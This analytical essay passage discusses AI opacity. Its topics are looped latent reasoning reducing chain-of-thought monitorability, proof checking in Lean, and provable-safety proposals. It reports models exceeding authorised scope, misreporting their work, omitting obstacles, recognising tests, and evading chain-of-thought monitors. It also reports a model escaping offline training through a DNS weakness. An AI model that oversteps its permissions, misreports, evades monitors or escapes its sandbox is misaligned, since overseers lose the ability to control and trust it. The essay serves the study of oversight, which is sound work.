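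Until recently, models with more than about a billion parameters solved fewer maths problems when they reasoned this way than when they wrote out their steps. Fan and colleagues nearly closed the gap in June 2026 with a method called LOTUS:

- After the question, the model receives 150 blank positions, 25 for each of six reasoning steps.
- It runs the whole network over all 150 positions at once, adds the results to the inputs and runs the network again, repeating this six times.
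- During training, the procedure turns the final numbers at each position into a prediction of one token in a written solution, and adjusts the model to improve these predictions.
- In use, the model does not turn these numbers into tokens. It writes only the answer.

They trained one version on solutions written as short formulas and another on solutions in full sentences.

| Three-billion-parameter model | Problems solved | Reasoning time per problem |
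|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 38.3% | none |
| Writes short formulas | 71.5% | 339 milliseconds |
| LOTUS, trained on short formulas | 70.0% | 133 milliseconds |
| Writes full sentences | 68.4% | 964 milliseconds |
| LOTUS, trained on full sentences | 68.1% | 141 milliseconds |

With short formulas, LOTUS loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy and reasons roughly two and a half times as fast. With full sentences, it reasons nearly seven times as fast and is almost exactly as accurate. The table also suggests that much of the text in full sentences helps the reader more than the model, since the model that wrote sentences took almost three times as long as the one that wrote formulas and solved slightly fewer problems.

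The reasoning was still partly readable. When Fan and colleagues turned LOTUS's final numbers into tokens, the most likely token matched the written solution 70.9 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, a step of ten tokens would come out intact only about 3 per cent of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because errors are likely to cluster and some mismatches may belong to other valid solutions. But the model calculates its answer from the numbers, not the tokens, so the tokens may leave out part of what the answer depends on. The numbers are also readable largely because training tied them to existing written solutions, which a model that found its own methods would not have.

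These results come from small models and school maths. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produces today's reasoning models, had done little to improve models that reason in vectors. It is therefore unclear whether the most capable models could reason as well in vectors as they do in words.

LOTUS is a kind of looped transformer, a network that uses the same layers several times. Looping does not have to replace written reasoning. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which passes each token through its 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model, and it still produces text one token at a time.

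Estimates of how much computing power looping saves vary widely. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Raschka describes a September 2026 study that estimated a saving of only 6.8 to 18 per cent in training. That study is a better guide to the effect of looping itself, because it kept the number of parameters and the computing power per token about the same for both designs. Even that saving is worth a lot to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

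### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitorability was fragile, and that models that reason in vectors might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. Some kinds of training pressure can also make written reasoning less revealing. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They accepted that a small decrease in monitorability might be justified if it made a model much better aligned, meaning more likely to do what people intend.

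OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI added that these findings came mostly from adversarial tests, and that Astra was better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a lack of flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the monitor relies on text that has become less informative.

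Shorter chains of thought may explain some of the decrease in monitorability, as Raschka suggests. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because OpenAI reports in its model card that monitorability is significantly lower "across most output token lengths" (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

Some safety researchers blamed looping after The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra used it. Raschka thinks Astra probably does, but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's calculation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitorability was declining for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. If he is right about the depth, Astra can do at most about twice as many steps in a row as GPT-4 before it writes a token, far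 too few to replace a long chain of thought. Kahn reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take looping much further.

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". One reason is that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, they are becoming much more capable when they don't write out any reasoning.

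The last reason is the most relevant to the old claim. If a problem takes twelve steps and a model can do only three before it has to write down a result, it must write at least three intermediate results. A model that can do six steps at a time needs to write only one, and a model that can do all twelve needs to write none. Chain of thought made models both more capable and easier to follow partly because they could do so little without it. As models become able to do more steps without writing, they may leave less of their reasoning for people to read.

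A more capable model could still write out its steps, so this does not support the claim of principle. But developers may increasingly have to accept longer texts and slower answers to keep reasoning readable. Pachocki hopes to make chains of thought easier to monitor, and to combine them with monitors that have direct access to the network's internal activity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because "others might" move further towards unreadable reasoning even if OpenAI does not.

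## How much analysis a system needs before it can be used

As the reasoning that models write out becomes less informative, developers have to decide whether to use systems they can only partly explain. Without fully understanding a system, they can still avoid trusting it blindly by testing it, checking its answers, extracting a readable program from it or limiting what it can do. All of these take some analysis, though not always of the system itself.

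### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although why it works is still uncertain. London concluded that doctors could also use an opaque AI if careful tests showed it was accurate.

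London also thought that medical explanations were often less reliable than trials. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because, in theory, this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials showed that the theory was false. A doctor who prefers treatments she can explain may therefore give her patients worse care. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

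*Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2025) reports the opposite suggestion, that preferring accurate but opaque systems may itself be a lethal prejudice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors working alone make the right decision in 80 per cent of cases. An opaque system is right in 92 per cent of cases, but doctors follow it only half the time. A readable system is right in 88 per cent, and they always follow it. If the doctors can't tell when the opaque system is right, they will be right in 86 per cent of cases with it and 88 per cent with the readable one. The opaque system would be the better choice if doctors trusted it enough, but an accuracy test does not measure that trust.

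In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks, described a cancer patient choosing between two surgeons. One is an AI that cures 90 per cent of patients but cannot explain how it works, and the other is a human who cures 80 per cent. Hinton asked whether the patient would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. He has also pointed out, in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, that people are opaque in a similar way, since they can read a written number without being able to explain how they did it.

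On those numbers, the AI surgeon is the better choice. But the example takes for granted that the cure rates will be the same for the next patient. Suppose 95 per cent of the patients in the trial had a common kind of tumour and 5 per cent had a rare kind. If the AI cured 92 per cent of the first group and 52 per cent of the second, its overall cure rate was

0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 52 = 90 per cent

At a hospital where 40 per cent of patients have the rare kind of tumour, the AI would cure only 76 per cent. A human surgeon who does equally well with both kinds would still cure 80 per cent. Researchers could find the problem without understanding the AI if the trial recorded which kind each patient had. If nobody knew the difference mattered, they might have to look inside the system.

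London wanted regulators to approve an AI only for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific illnesses. Developers would test it on patients from varied settings, compare it with existing care and keep checking it after doctors started using it. He thought the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk showed why such limits were needed, not why models should be readable. But the researchers discovered the danger through a readable model.

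Approval for specific tasks suits a system that looks for disease in pictures of the retina. It is much harder to apply to a language model, which people can ask to do almost anything.

Trials are also poor at detecting rare errors. Suppose an AI surgeon makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 operations. The chance that it makes none in a trial of 3,000 operations is

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74 per cent

A surgical AI that makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 operations would probably pass a clinical trial, then kill about 100 people in its first million operations. To be 95 per cent confident that fatal mistakes happen less than once in a million operations, researchers would need to see about three million operations without one. The same arithmetic applies to human surgeons, but they make different mistakes from one another, whereas every copy of an AI may fail on the same kind of patient. Engineers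 can sometimes rule out a rare failure because they understand the mechanism. For example, they can calculate that a bridge is strong enough for the heaviest load it could face. Explanations of large neural networks are still too incomplete to rule out failures in this way.

Drug trials have another advantage over tests of language models, because lithium works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. Some language models show signs of detecting when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

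Even a well-tested system can leave doctors and patients with unanswered questions. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* objects that opacity deprives patients of answers about their own treatment. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) says that doctors can't tell whether bias has affected a recommendation and have no rational way to settle a disagreement with the system. A partial explanation may help with both problems. The version in the Hastings Center Report, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. Such explanations can still be wrong, as Rudin warns, so researchers should measure whether they improve decisions, the way London would test a drug.

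### Checking the answer with a machine

People do not need to trust a system if they can check its answers, and checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Mathematics is the clearest case. In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts produced by AI. Many of them include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude's help. It has about 17 million lines, and reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months.

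A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked that:

- the formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it;
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors;
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement;
- several independent checking programs accept the proof.

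Only the first check depends on people's judgement of the mathematics, and the statement they had to judge is very short. In ordinary notation, it is

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement in Mathlib long before Alpöge's proof, so nobody had worded it to suit the proof.

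The statement must be right because a machine checks what someone wrote, not what they meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a formula that is true in ordinary arithmetic may be false in Lean, or the other way round. A theorem can also be true for an uninteresting reason. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no even prime is greater than 2.

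A proof can also rely on axioms that its author has added. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland found that Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The checking program could be wrong too. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year and people found several in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Some worried that an AI might exploit such a bug when it could not find a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, that comes with its own formal proof. Con-leche was one of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

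Mathematicians could trust the result without analysing Claude because they only had to understand one short statement and a few checking programs, which are far simpler than a language model. This is a strong argument against demanding full analysis of every system, at least when people can state exactly what they want.

However, the check left most of the mathematics unexplained. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2 December 2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. In this respect the proof is like Thompson's chess table, although people may later learn the ideas behind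 it. The University of Waterloo mathematician Michael Rubinstein has already published a draft explanation.

The proof is also no evidence that Claude is honest or safe. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so checking one is no evidence about Claude's next answer. Most of what people ask of a language model, such as a kind letter to a bereaved friend, can't be checked this way because there is no formal statement to check it against.

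### Turning a network into a program

Another way to avoid relying on an opaque network is to find out what it has learned and write that as an ordinary program. Researchers had begun to extract rules from neural networks by the time MIRI reviewed the subject in 2013, but the methods were primitive and few people used them.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the process for small networks in *Opening the AI Black Box*. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a list of numbers as a memory. Suppose such a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. After training, its memory might always be close to one of two lists of numbers. A program can label these 0 and 1 and record how each input changes the label:

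| Old label | Input | New label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program then searches for a short formula that fits the table, such as

new label = remainder when (old label + input) is divided by 2

and writes it as Python code. A person can read this code and prove that it works for a string of any length, which no number of tests could establish.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not. GPT-4, which tried to write the programs directly, solved 30. This shows that training can produce an opaque network for a task that a short, readable program does just as well. But the tasks were chosen to be simple enough for small networks, and the method depends on finding a tidy structure in the network's memory, so it would not reduce a language model's knowledge of geography or manners to a small table.

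Language models have since become much better at writing programs, which gives developers an easier way to get readable code from an opaque system. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select which changes to keep. It found a new rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, and Google said the rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources. Google chose the rule over a neural network trained for the same task because the rule performed better and engineers could read it, predict its behaviour and fix it.

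In this one task, AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is evidence against the claim that systems people can understand are less capable in practice, since the readable program was also the more capable one. The language models that proposed the rule remained opaque, but they were not needed once it was in use. The approach works only if people can test each program automatically and a program short enough to read can do the job.

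### Proving that a system will stay within limits

Some tasks may be too complicated for a readable program to handle. Developers might then leave the system opaque and prove that it can't cause certain kinds of harm. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that people should control very powerful AI this way. The AI would have to supply a proof that it meets requirements people have set. People could check the proof with a simple program, even if an untrusted system had found it.

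In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) divided the problem into three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may show only that harm is unlikely, for instance that its probability is below one in a million.

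Consider an opaque model that sets the dose for an insulin pump. A short program could check each dose and reduce it if it would bring the total for the afternoon above one unit. Engineers can prove that the pump never exceeds this limit without knowing anything about the model. But the patient cares about her blood sugar, which becomes dangerous if it falls too low. Suppose it starts at 8, the danger level is 4, and the world model assumes that one unit of insulin lowers it by at most 3. Then

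lowest possible level = 8 − (1 × 3) = 5

and the patient is safe. If she goes for a long run and each unit now lowers her blood sugar by 5, it falls to 3. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model was wrong.

The main objection to proposals of this kind is that a formal proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards at the time of use. The computer scientist John Fox made this point in 1993, in a passage quoted by MIRI. He thought designers could hope to know all the relevant conditions only for "closed" systems, and that every real system is to some extent open. Hardware faults, user mistakes and incompatible versions of other software can all make a correct program fail.

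A recent incident shows how easily designers can miss something. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model that was supposed to be training offline got past its restrictions through a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Nobody had proved that the restrictions would hold, but even a proof that the model could not open an ordinary web connection would not have helped if the world model used in the proof had left out DNS.

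It can also be hard to specify what counts as harm. A dose of insulin is a number, but an answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, and its effect depends on what the reader already believes. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI could help people write world models and specifications. People would still have to judge whether these were right, which is far harder for a whole society than for a one-line statement about the zeta function.

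Proofs of narrower properties are more realistic, as verified software such as seL4 shows. An engineer could prove that a program never sends a file outside a company or never moves a robot's arm beyond a certain point. Such limits can reduce capability by forbidding some useful actions. For example, limiting an insulin pump to doses below two units would protect most patients but give too little insulin to someone who needed two. Engineers who understand the model and the patient better need to forbid fewer useful doses.

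### A capable model that OpenAI held back

A capable system may be of little use if its developers do not trust it enough to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users about its work. In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission, tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had done.

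The model had improved in other respects. Jain said it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. For example, a user might ask a model to repair a program when the repair needs a file the model has no permission to open. A model that gives up easily would stop there, but a persistent one may look for another way to open the file when it should ask the user.

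OpenAI found these problems by testing the model's behaviour, so it could decide against release without fully explaining them. A better explanation might have helped OpenAI fix them. Training might have failed to teach the model what it was allowed to do, or it might have taught the limit but rewarded finishing tasks even when that meant breaking it. Clearer examples might fix the first problem, while the second might require a change in the rewards. If engineers could trace the decision inside the model, they could tell these cases apart and check whether a repair had removed the cause or only taught the model to hide the problem. They might also have found the problem earlier in training, when it would have been easier to correct.

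But better analysis might not have saved the October release. Engineers can know why a model breaks rules and still not know how to stop it without making it less persistent. They also have to decide what permission a user has given, which is often unclear from the request. If OpenAI had understood the model completely and found that it would keep exceeding its authority, the company would have had a stronger reason to withhold it. The case therefore shows that a capable model can lose its usefulness when people can't rely on it, but it is weaker evidence that poor understanding of the model was the cause.

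OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had also resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

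OpenAI therefore relied on tests and what it called its strongest safeguards yet, rather than waiting for a model that was easier to understand. Thezvi argues that similar scores are a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone can't show whether he is right, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could get the same results as one that always behaves well.
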